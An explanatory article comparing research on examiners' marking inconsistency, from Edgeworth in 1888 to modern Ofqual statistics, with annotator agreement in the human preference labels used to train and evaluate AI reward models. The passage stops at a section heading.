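# Grader inconsistency: what examination research implies for human feedback and AI evaluation

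## How examination marks and AI feedback labels are produced and checked

Grader inconsistency is the variation in the grades that competent graders give to the same piece of work. A grader can be a teacher marking a history essay, a contractor choosing the better of two chatbot answers, or a language model scoring another model's output. Researchers have measured examiners' inconsistency since 1888, and examination boards have designed much of their procedure to deal with it. AI developers met the problem much later. They now train and test language models on human judgements of advice, explanations, stories and other work that no program can check against an answer key.

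Whether a finding about examiners also holds for the people who judge AI answers depends on who the graders are, what they see, and who checks them.

### The path of an examination script

England's school examinations are a well-documented example. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Exam boards, overseen by the regulator Ofqual, set and mark the papers. Each paper has a mark scheme, which sets out what earns marks. A candidate's written answers to one paper are called a script. Ofqual's guide for teachers, *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), explains that boards typically split scripts into single questions, so that one examiner marks many candidates' answers to the same question. Nine in ten examiners mark on a screen, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. A candidate's total is therefore often the sum of marks from several examiners, none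 of whom knows the candidate's name or school.

Nearly all examiners are or have been teachers. In *Survey of examiners 2022*, Ikurior, Stringer and Keys (2023) analysed 14,962 replies, from about a quarter of the workforce, and found that respondents had on average taught for 20 years and examined for 10. About 12% were new to examining. Examiners chose whether to reply, so the averages may be off, but a 2018 survey had nearly the same results. Team leaders (17% of respondents) and principal examiners or moderators (6%) rank above the ordinary markers.

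Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) requires each examiner to mark a sample of real answers to the board's standard before starting the actual marking. Tes, a magazine for teachers, describes this test as an online practice exam in which examiners mark answers that the principal examiner has already marked.

Checking continues once live marking begins. Senior examiners choose some answers in advance and set a definitive mark for each. The board puts these "seeds" into an examiner's queue without warning and compares the examiner's marks with the definitive ones. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers. For longer answers, the board usually allows a tolerance. In an example from Tes, any mark from 13 to 16 counts as correct on a 20-mark question. An examiner whose marks differ too much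 from the definitive ones may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking. Some boards also have two examiners independently mark a random sample of long answers. Some of these boards award the higher mark if the two are close enough, and others award the more senior examiner's mark.

Despite its name, the definitive mark is a decision by experienced people. Rhead and colleagues found that boards kept no formal record of exactly who had set each one, and had to assume that the method of setting it introduced no bias. With that assumption, the results can look very good. In the 2015 physics data, examiners matched the definitive mark on 94.7% of about 2.2 million marked seeds and missed it by more than one mark on only 0.6%. But most physics questions carry six marks or fewer and leave little room for opinion. Across all subjects, exact agreement fell steeply as the maximum mark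 for a question rose.

The last step turns marks into grades. Analysts at the board compare this year's candidates with earlier ones to find likely grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. Senior examiners then compare scripts near those marks with last year's boundary scripts and recommend the final boundaries. Whether a marking error changes a grade therefore depends less on the error's size than on how close the mark is to a boundary. With a boundary at 60, losing two marks to an error lowers the grade of a candidate who deserved 61 but not of one who deserved 67.

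### Three kinds of human judgement in AI

AI developers call the people who judge model outputs annotators, and most often ask them for preference labels. A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt an annotator preferred. OpenAI used such labels to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time.

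Later projects mostly show annotators two answers and ask how much better one is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six choices, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, and a seventh for cases where neither answer was valid. Annotators could not choose a tie, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

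Ratings on a scale are closer to ordinary marks. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators score every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same annotator rated both answers to a prompt, one after the other, so even these scores were not given in isolation. The team chose this method because they had found that it made the scores better calibrated.

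The remaining method is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Experts often write the criteria, as doctors did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, and a model grader, a language model that judges answers, often applies them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a formula for combining such verdicts into one score. The formula adds the weight of each requirement the answer meets, subtracts the weight of each listed fault it commits, and divides the total by the most an answer could earn. If a rubric has requirements worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth 2, an answer that meets only the larger requirement scores 5/8 (0.625) without the fault and 3/8 (0.375) with it.

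The checks on annotators vary much more than the checks on examiners. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a compulsory calibration phase similar to an examination board's qualifying test. Only annotators who agreed well enough with expert labels went on to live work. *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on judging fiction, used English students as annotators, and reviewers looked at a random sample after every 50 groups of stories. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models had the loosest checks of the three. Its researchers favoured the most prolific crowd workers and did not filter them by agreement or by any other direct measure of quality.

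That last detail comes from Chalkidis (2025), *Decoding Alignment*, which searched the public documents of six model families for such details. Three of the six described their early annotation well, but all six now publish little or nothing about annotation. Human labels are still in use; for example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's data sources. But outsiders know far more about how GCSEs are graded than about how a leading chatbot's training labels are produced.

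### From preference labels to a reward model

A developer cannot ask a person to judge every answer a model writes during training. So the developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers annotators would prefer, then uses its predictions in place of human judgments.

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every answer has some hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, with a the score of A and b the score of B, this becomes:

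P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They feed in the prompt with answer A, then with answer B, and get two scores, say 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice, which makes it 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After a vote for A, it might widen the gap from 1.0 to 1.2, which raises the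 predicted probability to 0.77 and cuts the loss to 0.26. After a vote for B, it would narrow the gap. Developers usually go through the whole dataset once in this way.

When annotators disagree, the gap between the two responses' scores reflects how they split. If eight in ten prefer A, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. The gap is the same whether the two dissenters were careless or had different tastes.

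Two features of the method have no counterpart in marking. First, its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the scores of all answers to a prompt has no effect on them. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that such scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, whereas a mark of 14 should mean the same thing on every candidate's script. Second, each ranking produces many related labels. A contractor who ranks nine answers generates 36 pairs. OpenAI's team found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled such pairs into the data as if they were separate observations, so they processed all the pairs from one ranking together.

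The finished reward model then scores new answers from the model in training. The developer adjusts that model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

### Reliability, validity and the measures of agreement

Reliability is the extent to which a grade would stay the same with another grader or on another occasion. Researchers often express it as a proportion. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines it as the proportion of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things being tested. If the marks for a set of essays have a variance of 100, and real differences between the essays account for 80 of that, the reliability is 0.80.

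Validity is how far a grade reflects the quality that the grader set out to measure. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* distinguishes it from reliability with the example of a bathroom scale, which can show the same figure every time but does not measure height. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives a classroom example. Observers who grade a pupil's engagement by counting raised hands will agree almost perfectly, but their grades will be invalid because they will all miss the pupil who follows every word in silence. It is hard for a grade to be valid but unreliable, since a grade that changes with every grader cannot track anything closely. Seeds test whether an examiner matches the senior examiners, so they cannot expose a mistake that the senior examiners share.

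Research on graders often uses three statistics. One is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant gap between the two sets does not affect it. If one examiner gives three essays 10, 12 and 15 and a harsher one gives them 5, 7 and 10, the correlation is 1 although the agreement rate is zero.

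Kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. Two people who never look at the work, but each roll a die and answer "yes" only on a six, will agree 72% of the time. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. The correction matters most when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 answers as acceptable or faulty:

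| | Grader 2: acceptable | Grader 2: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: acceptable | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Grader 1: faulty | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 answers. But each calls 88% of answers acceptable, so they would agree by chance on 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), which is 0.05. Of the 22 answers that at least one grader called faulty, both called two faulty. If each grader had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

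For marks on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts marks that are close together as partial agreement. In the quadratic form, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. No single value of kappa, weighted or unweighted, separates good data from bad. Recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8, and Thomas and colleagues prefer to use it to find disagreements rather than as a pass mark.

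Measured agreement also depends on which labels are included. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues report an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. Clearer guidelines, human reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the answers on which annotators still differed widely raised it to 0.791. By the end, they and their contractor had discarded about half of all annotations. The range is even wider for preference labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a weighted kappa of 0.389 for some 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the 9,125 pairs in the filtered release and 0.890 for their new data.

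Their filter keeps the three annotations that agree best. Suppose five annotators answer −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, where a minus sign favours the first response. The filter keeps +1, +2 and +2, so the published label favours the second response fairly confidently, even though two of the five annotators preferred the first. The kappa of 0.89 measures agreement only among the annotations the filter kept, so it is not the chance-corrected agreement between two annotators picked at random.

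### Examiners and annotators compared

| | School examinations in England | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Training of graders | Training on the mark scheme, then a test on real answers | From a calibration test against expert labels to almost no screening |
| Length of service | 10 years on average | Rarely published |
| Monitoring | Hidden seeds during marking; examiners retrained or stopped | Spot checks and reviews; weak annotators and outlying labels often removed afterwards |
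| Labels per item | Usually one, with a second for a sample | One in some datasets, three to five in others |
| Judged singly or in pairs | Singly | In pairs or rankings for preferences; singly for ratings and rubrics |
| What the grade decides | One candidate's result | How a model behaves, or its score on a benchmark |

These differences limit what one field can borrow from the other, for example in monitoring graders. More than 6,400 annotators worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which contains 40,476 pairs with three surviving labels each, so the average annotator contributed about 19 of those labels. At an examination board's usual rate, 19 items would include only one seed, which is too few to tell whether a grader is harsh, careless or unlucky. Boards can judge individual examiners because each one marks many answers to the same question. AI developers who spread the work over thousands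 of people have to rely on several labels per item instead.

An exam board must give every candidate a mark, including those whose essays split the examiners, so agreement figures from live marking include the kind of scripts that a dataset builder could delete. Most examination research also concerns one answer marked on a scale by an experienced teacher, so a percentage from that setting cannot simply be used as the error rate of annotators who compare two chatbot answers. The causes of disagreement are more likely to carry over than its size, but each still needs its own test on AI data.

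## How far graders disagree with each other and with themselves

Two examiners who give an essay 60 and 68 may consistently disagree about it, or their opinions may be so unsteady that the marks might have been reversed on another day. Researchers cannot tell which from one pair of marks, so they have run two kinds of study, one in which different graders mark the same work and one in which the same grader marks it again after enough time to forget the first mark.

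An examiner's mark can be modelled as the quality of the script, plus that examiner's lasting opinion (general harshness, say, or a dislike of long introductions), plus a momentary error that would be different next week. If the lasting part has variance L² across examiners and the momentary part has variance M², the difference between two examiners' marks for the same script has variance 2L² + 2M², while the difference between one examiner's two marks for it has variance 2M². If L is 4 marks and M is 3, two examiners typically differ by about 7 marks, and one examiner's two readings by about 4. Getting all the examiners to share one opinion would remove the lasting differences but not the momentary errors.

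### Edgeworth and the chance of a reversed result

*A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) cites an 1888 paper by the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth as the earliest known study of grader disagreement. Edgeworth set out the mathematics in an 1890 sequel, *Problems in Probabilities*. He wanted to know how far success in a competitive examination depends on "the accident of one examiner rather than another" doing the marking.

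Edgeworth started from an analogy with measurement. Repeated observations of one quantity scatter around a centre in a regular way, and he thought competent examiners' marks for one piece of work would do the same. To test a case halfway between measuring and judging, he asked 96 people to guess his weight. The guesses followed the bell-shaped normal curve fairly well, and their average was his actual weight, 10 stone 11 pounds. But when he asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign, half of them guessed about 50 or more, though the answer is six. Edgeworth used "true mark" to mean the average of the marks that an unlimited number of equally competent examiners would give. The banknote guesses show how far such an average can be from the truth when everyone errs in the same direction.

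Edgeworth's best data were the marks that two examiners had each given to the same 400 English compositions. The typical discrepancy between the two marks, measured as the root mean square of the differences, was 67 marks, or 30% of the average mark of 227. Part of it came from one examiner being more generous throughout, by about 20 marks. A constant difference does not change the order of the candidates, so Edgeworth removed it by subtracting 20² from 67² and taking the square root, which leaves a discrepancy of 64 marks, or 28%. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about which compositions were better. Discrepancies were somewhat smaller in other subjects, at 15% for school geometry and history, 20% for Latin prose and 21% for philosophy at Oxford.

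Edgeworth then estimated how often a different examiner would have changed the outcome. In one competition, 171 candidates sat about ten papers each for 50 government clerkships. He assumed a discrepancy of 15% on each paper, the lowest he had observed, and calculated that another equally competent set of examiners would probably have replaced 7 of the 50 winners. He counted only 17 winners as "safe", meaning that the odds against their losing their places were about 100 to 1. These estimates already allow for errors partly cancelling across the ten papers.

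Chance affects the result more when two candidates are compared on a single paper. Suppose the winner of a Latin prose prize leads the loser by 50% of their average mark. Edgeworth put the chance that another examiner would reverse the result at "say one in a hundred", which looks too low on his own figures. If two examiners' marks for one script typically differ by 20%, the gap between two scripts typically differs from examiner to examiner by about 28% (20 times the square root of 2). Assuming a normal curve, another examiner would then reverse the result about four times in a hundred, or about 19 times in a hundred if the lead were 25%.

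### One paper in front of many teachers

The best-known American studies are by Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott. In 1912 they sent the same two high-school English papers to 200 schools and analysed 142 replies. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, reports that the highest and lowest marks were 37 points apart on a 100-point scale for one paper and 44 for the other. The pupils' own teachers had given 80 and 75, while the median marks from the other teachers were 87.2 and 78.8. Twenty-two of the other teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed.

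The ranges are startling, but a range depends entirely on the two most extreme graders and tends to widen as more graders take part. Starch and Elliott also calculated the probable error, the distance from the centre within which half of the marks fall. Brookhart and colleagues list it as 4.0 points for one English paper and 4.8 for the other. With those probable errors, half of all pairs of teachers would differ by less than about six points on the first paper and seven on the second. Differences of that size are still enough to change many grades, though they are much smaller than 44 points.

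In 1913 Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a geometry paper, marked by 138 teachers, and a history paper, marked by 122. The probable error was 7.5 for geometry, much larger than for English, and 7.7 for history. They attributed the variation to the examiner and the method of examination rather than the subject. In a separate study that year, Starch divided the error among several causes, including differences in teachers' standards and in the weight they gave to different parts of an answer.

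Three of the sixteen studies that Brookhart and colleagues reviewed argued that concern about inconsistent grading was exaggerated. In 1910 Jacoby had six astronomy professors mark 11 examinations and found little variation, although the students' work was uniformly good. In 1927 Bolton had 22 teachers from one district mark 24 arithmetic papers and judged them consistent, with an average deviation of 5.1 points out of 100. Shriner reported in 1930 that the typical teacher's marks correlated with the average marks at 0.946 in algebra and 0.917 in English.

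These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. On a normal curve, the average deviation is about 1.18 times the probable error, so Starch and Elliott's English papers had average deviations of roughly 4.7 and 5.7. Bolton's reassuring figure of 5.1 lies between them. Shriner's correlations show that teachers could rank a mixed set of papers well. But correlations don't measure differences in how severely teachers mark, and it is easier to match the average of 25 teachers than the marks of another single teacher.

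Better evidence that examiners can mark consistently comes from the College Entrance Examination Board, which examined applicants to American colleges. *On the Reliability of Examination Markings* (1922), a reader's letter in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, describes a study of the board's papers from June 1921. Researchers drew 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers at random, and two readers marked each one independently. The correlation between the two readings was 0.986 for algebra and 0.956 for geometry. The letter's writer concluded that the first reading was "entirely reliable", which slightly overstates the result. If the marks had a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.956 would still leave a typical difference of about 6 points between two readings. Even so, the readers agreed closely in geometry, the subject in which Starch and Elliott had found their teachers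 so far apart. The board's readers had common instructions and had worked together for several days under supervisors who wanted uniform marking, whereas Starch and Elliott's teachers had marked alone, each by the custom of a different school.

Training without that shared practice may do much less. Brimi, an English teacher in Tennessee, repeated the 1912 experiment in 2008 with teachers from a single district. All had spent at least 16 hours learning the same method of assessing writing, which covers seven traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice. But each teacher built a personal 100-point scheme from the traits and marked without consulting anyone. The 73 who used the 100-point scale gave the same essay marks from 50 to 96. Ten gave it an A, 18 a B, 30 a C, 9 a D and 6 an F. The standard deviation of 9.6 corresponds to a probable error of about 6.4, so these trained teachers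 agreed less well than the untrained ones of 1912. The essay argued against abortion, and Brimi accepts that the teachers' own views may have widened the spread, though there is no way to tell by how much from a single essay.

### The Hartog and Rhodes inquiry

The largest early British study began after an international conference on examinations in 1931. Sir Philip Hartog and the statistician E. C. Rhodes published the results in 1935 as *An Examination of Examinations*. They took real scripts from several public examinations, removed all traces of the first marking, and paid experienced examiners the usual fees to mark them again independently. They also staged interviews like those the Civil Service used. The results below come from a review in The Spectator, *The Examiners Examined* (1936).

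| Examination | Examiners | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| School Certificate, English | 7 examiners, 48 candidates | All seven put only one candidate in the same class |
| Special Place, for secondary-school entry at 10 to 12 | Pairs of examiners with detailed mark schemes | Marks for one candidate varied by 63 out of 200 |
| College scholarship, English essay | 5 examiners | Average range of 19.6 marks per candidate, and a largest range of 36 out of 100 |
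| University honours, history | 5 examiners for one paper, 10 for each of three others | Average difference of a whole class; largest difference of 18 grades on a scale of 24 |
| Civil Service interview | Two separate boards | Average difference of 37 marks out of 300; each board's first choice came 11th or 13th with the other |

In the scholarship essay, 17 candidates got a first from at least one of the five examiners, but none got a first from more than three. One candidate got a first from one examiner and a fourth from another. The reviewer concluded that pure chance played "a predominant part" in public examinations.

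One reader, a Mr Mackenzie, objected in a letter to The Spectator (1936) that no important examination relied on a single unchecked examiner, and that examiners without an agreed standard were bound to use different parts of the scale. He thought the inquiry should have looked at how examiners ranked the candidates. The reviewer replied that the pamphlet discussed all of this.

Bone (1936), an Oxford don, made a more precise complaint about the history honours results in *An Examination of Examinations*, a letter with the same title as the pamphlet. Bone pointed out that the same symbol meant different things to different examiners. One examiner used β for the lowest second-class mark, while another used it for a good second. Such differences were to be expected, since the examiners came from nine universities. Comparing their marks therefore mixed differences in how they judged the candidates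 with differences in how they used the symbols. Bone wanted to know whether they agreed on who the best candidates were.

Hartog's reply to The Spectator (1936) cites 145 correlations that Rhodes had calculated between the orders in which pairs of examiners placed the candidates. The average was about 0.45 on three of the papers and 0.26 on the fourth, and some of the correlations were negative. Hartog also described two examiners who drew the class boundaries in nearly the same places. They agreed completely about two candidates, but where one examiner gave another two candidates a second and a first, the other almost exactly reversed the verdicts.

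Bone was right that raw marks exaggerate this kind of disagreement, but much of it remains after the labels are taken away, as Hartog argued. The correlations need careful interpretation because honours candidates are a selected group, closer in ability than the applicants who sat the College Board's algebra paper, and the same marking errors produce a lower correlation when the real differences between candidates are smaller. But those small differences are the ones that matter when a university decides who gets a first.

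### The same examiner on a second occasion

An examiner can also disagree with his own earlier mark, which different meanings of β cannot explain. Hartog and Rhodes tested examiners' consistency with themselves using 15 School Certificate history scripts, all of which had originally received the same moderate mark. Fourteen examiners each gave every script a mark out of 96 and a verdict of Failure, Pass or Credit, then later marked the scripts again. *Chance of Pass* (1935), a short news report in the Timaru Herald, gives the interval as 12 to 19 months.

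Marks ranged from 21 to 70 on the first occasion and from 16 to 71 on the second. One examiner's two marks for the same script were 30 apart. The 14 examiners each gave a verdict on 15 scripts, and 92 of those 210 verdicts (44%) changed on the second occasion. Nine of them moved two classes, from Failure to Credit or the reverse. One examiner changed his verdict on 8 of the 15 scripts.

Those 92 changes are probably the inquiry's most quoted result, but they do not show how often examiners in general reverse themselves, because the original examiner had judged all the scripts to be middling. Examiners would have found it easier to decide on a set that included some excellent and some hopeless scripts, and would have changed fewer of their decisions. Mackenzie's objection also has some force here. After a year, an examiner may have forgotten the standard he used, and may mark every script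 a little higher or lower than before. That would still be a fault if the two markings fell in different years of a real examination, but it would do less harm to the order of candidates within one year.

Graders changed their marks less over shorter intervals, but the changes were still substantial. In 1925, Hulten had 30 English teachers mark five compositions twice, two months apart, and a fifth of the verdicts changed between pass and fail. Edgeworth had earlier reported a case from a London school, where a Mrs Bryant re-marked 40 geometry papers after some weeks. Her two sets of marks differed by 12%, after a correction for a change in the scale she used. The discrepancy between different examiners in school geometry and history was 15%. The two figures come from different papers, so the difference between them is not meaningful, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between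 examiners reflects each examiner's own inconsistency.

In 1930 Eells looked at this more directly by having 61 teachers mark answers to three geography questions and two history questions, then mark them again 11 weeks later. The correlation between the two occasions ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. If each correlation compares the 61 teachers on one answer, as the design suggests, it estimates the lasting share of the disagreement among them, which is L² / (L² + M²) in the terms used above. On that reading, between a quarter and a half of the variance came from opinions the teachers still held 11 weeks later, and the rest was momentary.

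In a 1924 study by Ashbaugh, 55 education students marked one arithmetic paper on three occasions. Their average mark stayed the same each time, even though individual marks changed. An examination board that checked only the average would have missed these changes.

### GCSE and A level grades today

English exam boards hide pre-marked answers in each examiner's queue, and now have millions of comparisons between examiners' marks and definitive marks. In a 2018 update to their earlier work, Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million of these comparisons, mostly from 2017 examinations, to estimate how likely a candidate is to receive the grade that the definitive marks would give.

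The calculation for a whole qualification starts with the average and variance, for each question, of the gap between examiners' marks and the definitive ones. Adding these up over all the questions, on the assumption that errors on different questions are independent, gives the likely spread of error in a candidate's total. Suppose a paper has 20 questions, each with a standard deviation of half a mark. The variances add up to 5, so the standard deviation of the total is about 2.2 marks. A candidate whose definitive total is 3 marks above one grade boundary and 5 below the next then has about a 90% chance of getting the right grade. A candidate exactly on a boundary has about an even chance. The last step averages these chances over the marks that real candidates received.

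The chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the chance of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. The definitive grade was more likely for a whole qualification than for the separate papers within it, because harsh marks on some questions are often offset by generous marks on others.

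A probability of 0.52 does not mean that 48% of the grades were wrong. The boards record a single definitive mark for each answer, but for a long essay another mark may be just as defensible, and counting such marks as correct would raise the figure. The figure also falls when a paper doesn't spread candidates out, because the grade boundaries then lie close together and ordinary marking errors change more grades. Some of the assumptions make the figure too high, because the calculation treats machine-marked questions as perfectly accurate and an examiner may remember an answer that turns up twice.

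These figures also measure how much an examiner differs from a standard, and two ordinary examiners will usually differ more from each other than either does from the standard. Edgeworth had already made this distinction when he estimated that a second set of examiners would displace about 8% of the successful candidates for the Indian Civil Service, while the average verdict of many examiners would displace only about 6%.

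On single questions, examiners in England seem to agree with each other about as often as examiners elsewhere. Rhead and colleagues collected international studies of questions worth about six marks, in which examiners gave exactly the same mark between 46% and 75% of the time. In England, the rates for six-mark questions in seven subjects fell within that range and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017.

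According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), schools and colleges challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades awarded in summer 2025, and boards changed 1.1% of all grades. Of the challenged GCSE grades, 24.2% changed. Almost every change was upwards, and fewer than one in a thousand challenged grades went down.

Neither the 1.1% nor the 24.2% is an estimate of how often marking produces the wrong grade, because schools choose which grades to challenge. They have most reason to challenge when a pupil has just missed an important grade. At GCSE they most often challenged a grade 3, one below the 4 that pupils often need for further study or training. A small correction upwards can raise the grade of a candidate just under a boundary, but a small correction downwards will seldom lower it. That would explain why hardly any grades fell even though about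 30% of the changes to GCSE component marks were reductions. Candidates who were marked too generously have no reason to complain, so those errors are not counted. In a review, the board changes a mark where the reviewer finds an error, which also differs from having someone mark the work afresh without seeing the first mark.

### Agreement among annotators

Developers of language models have usually reported a simpler measure, the share of comparisons in which two people chose the same answer. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), contractors at OpenAI chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, even though they had written the instructions. The margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that the contractors agreed with the researchers more often than the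 researchers agreed with each other.

The contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had supplied no training labels agreed on 77.3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, whom the company had not selected for agreement.

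Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. Anthropic's rate is in the lower half of that range, and OpenAI's rates are close to the middle. If every comparison were equally hard and annotators strayed from the majority view independently, 73% agreement would mean that each strayed about one time in six, and 63% about one time in four. The disagreement rates of 27% and 37% are therefore not the percentages of labels that are mistaken. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and annotators may be nearly unanimous on some and evenly split on others.

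The treatment of ties can change measured agreement more than better annotators would. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that people agreed on 63% of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when ties were excluded. Removing outlying labels also raises measured agreement, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, which reports a kappa of 0.89 after doing so.

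Examination results can be put on the same footing as these agreement rates where there is a correlation between two examiners. If the marks follow a normal curve, the chance that both examiners prefer the same one of two randomly chosen scripts is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. Rhodes's average of 0.45 gives about 65%.

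| Graders | Published figure | Agreement on the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| College Board readers, algebra, 1921 | Correlation 0.986 | About 95% |
| College Board readers, geometry, 1921 | Correlation 0.956 | About 91% |
| Honours history examiners, three papers, 1930s | Correlation 0.45 | About 65% |
| Honours history examiners, fourth paper, 1930s | Correlation 0.26 | About 58% |
| OpenAI contractors and researchers, summaries, 2020 | Agreement 77% | 77% |
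| InstructGPT's training contractors, 2022 | Agreement 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic crowd workers and researchers, 2022 | Agreement about 63% | About 63% |

On this measure the annotators do about as well as the professors who marked history honours papers in the 1930s, or somewhat better, and far worse than supervised readers of algebra. The comparison is rough because the examiners compared candidates across a whole group, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to one prompt. Those answers often come from the same model and may be nearly equal in quality, much like the 15 history scripts that all began with the same mark. Low agreement on such material may be due as much to the closeness of the answers as to any carelessness by the annotators.

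Most of the other examination figures have no counterpart in preference data. The 44-point range on Starch and Elliott's paper depends on how many teachers marked it, and Ofqual's 0.52 depends on where the grade boundaries lie. The share of challenged grades that changed, 24%, depends on which grades schools chose to challenge. Conversely, the kappa of 0.89 for filtered labels has no counterpart in live marking.

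Hulten's pass-or-fail verdicts are closer in form to preference labels, and his teachers repeated 80% of them. To compare annotators with that figure, a developer would have to show them the same pairs twice. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Is Key*, reviewed research in natural language processing and found that studies rarely report how far annotators agree with themselves. In their own experiments on four text-labelling tasks, annotators changed about a quarter of their answers the second time.

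Those tasks did not involve choosing between chatbot answers, so the one-quarter figure may not apply to preference annotation. If it did, two annotators with the same tastes would agree only 75% of the time, which is about the rate among OpenAI's contractors. But the published rates are equally compatible with each annotator being perfectly consistent and all the disagreement coming from lasting differences between people. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using a dataset in which nobody judges the same pair twice, however many annotators judge each pair. The missing test would take little extra work, because with a workforce as large as HelpSteer3-Preference's, repeating one comparison per annotator would be enough to estimate how consistent annotators are as a group.

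## Where disagreement comes from: severity, use of the scale and differing weights

Apart from momentary error, graders disagree for several lasting reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One grader may be harsher than another, or may avoid very high and very low marks. Two graders may value different things in an answer. If a board knows an examiner is two marks too harsh, it can add two marks to every script that examiner marked, but that won't help if the examiner ranked the scripts in the wrong order.

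Daniel Starch tried to measure the causes of disagreement separately in 1913. He had ten instructors at the University of Wisconsin each mark the same ten examination papers in freshman English. Brookhart and colleagues list his total error as 5.4 points out of 100 and give his division of it:

| Cause | Points |
|---|---|
| Different standards in different schools | Almost 0 |
| Different standards among teachers | 1.0 |
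| Different weights for parts of a paper, including content and form | 2.1 |
| "Pure inability to distinguish between closely allied degrees of merit" | 2.2 |

Starch got these figures by subtraction. The average deviation was 5.4 points for marks from teachers in different schools and 5.3 for marks from the ten Wisconsin instructors, so differences between schools seemed to add only 0.1. He then moved each instructor's marks up or down until all ten instructors had the same average. The deviation fell from 5.3 to 4.3, and he attributed that 1.0 to differences in the teachers' standards. When teachers marked their own papers again without seeing the first marks, the deviation was 2.2. Starch attributed this to teachers' inability to distinguish papers of similar quality, and the remaining 2.1 to differing weights.

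So the figure for weights is the disagreement that the other causes did not explain, and Starch never observed what weights his instructors used. Healy gathered more direct evidence in 1935 by asking trained judges to re-examine 175 compositions that 50 teachers had graded. Errors of format and usage had affected the teachers' grades more than the quality of the ideas had.

Simple subtraction also makes severity look too small. Starch should have subtracted the squares, as Edgeworth did. The fall from 5.3 to 4.3 would then mean that differences in standards produced about a third of the instructors' squared error, rather than the fifth that Starch's figures suggest.

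### Three graders and four answers

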